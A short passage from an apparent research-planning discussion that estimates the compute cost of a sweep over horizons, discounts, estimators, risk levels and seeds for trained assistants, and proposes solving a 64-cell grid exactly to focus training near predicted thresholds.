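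Computing time would limit how many trained assistants an experimenter could include. Three horizons, four discounts, four estimators, ten risk levels and 20 seeds make 9,600 runs. Each evaluation seed in the experiments by Myers and colleagues took around 5 to 10 hours. At that rate, the full set would take at least 48,000 hours. Solving a 64-cell grid exactly takes far less computation, so the experimenter could do that for every combination and train assistants only at risks close to the predicted thresholds.
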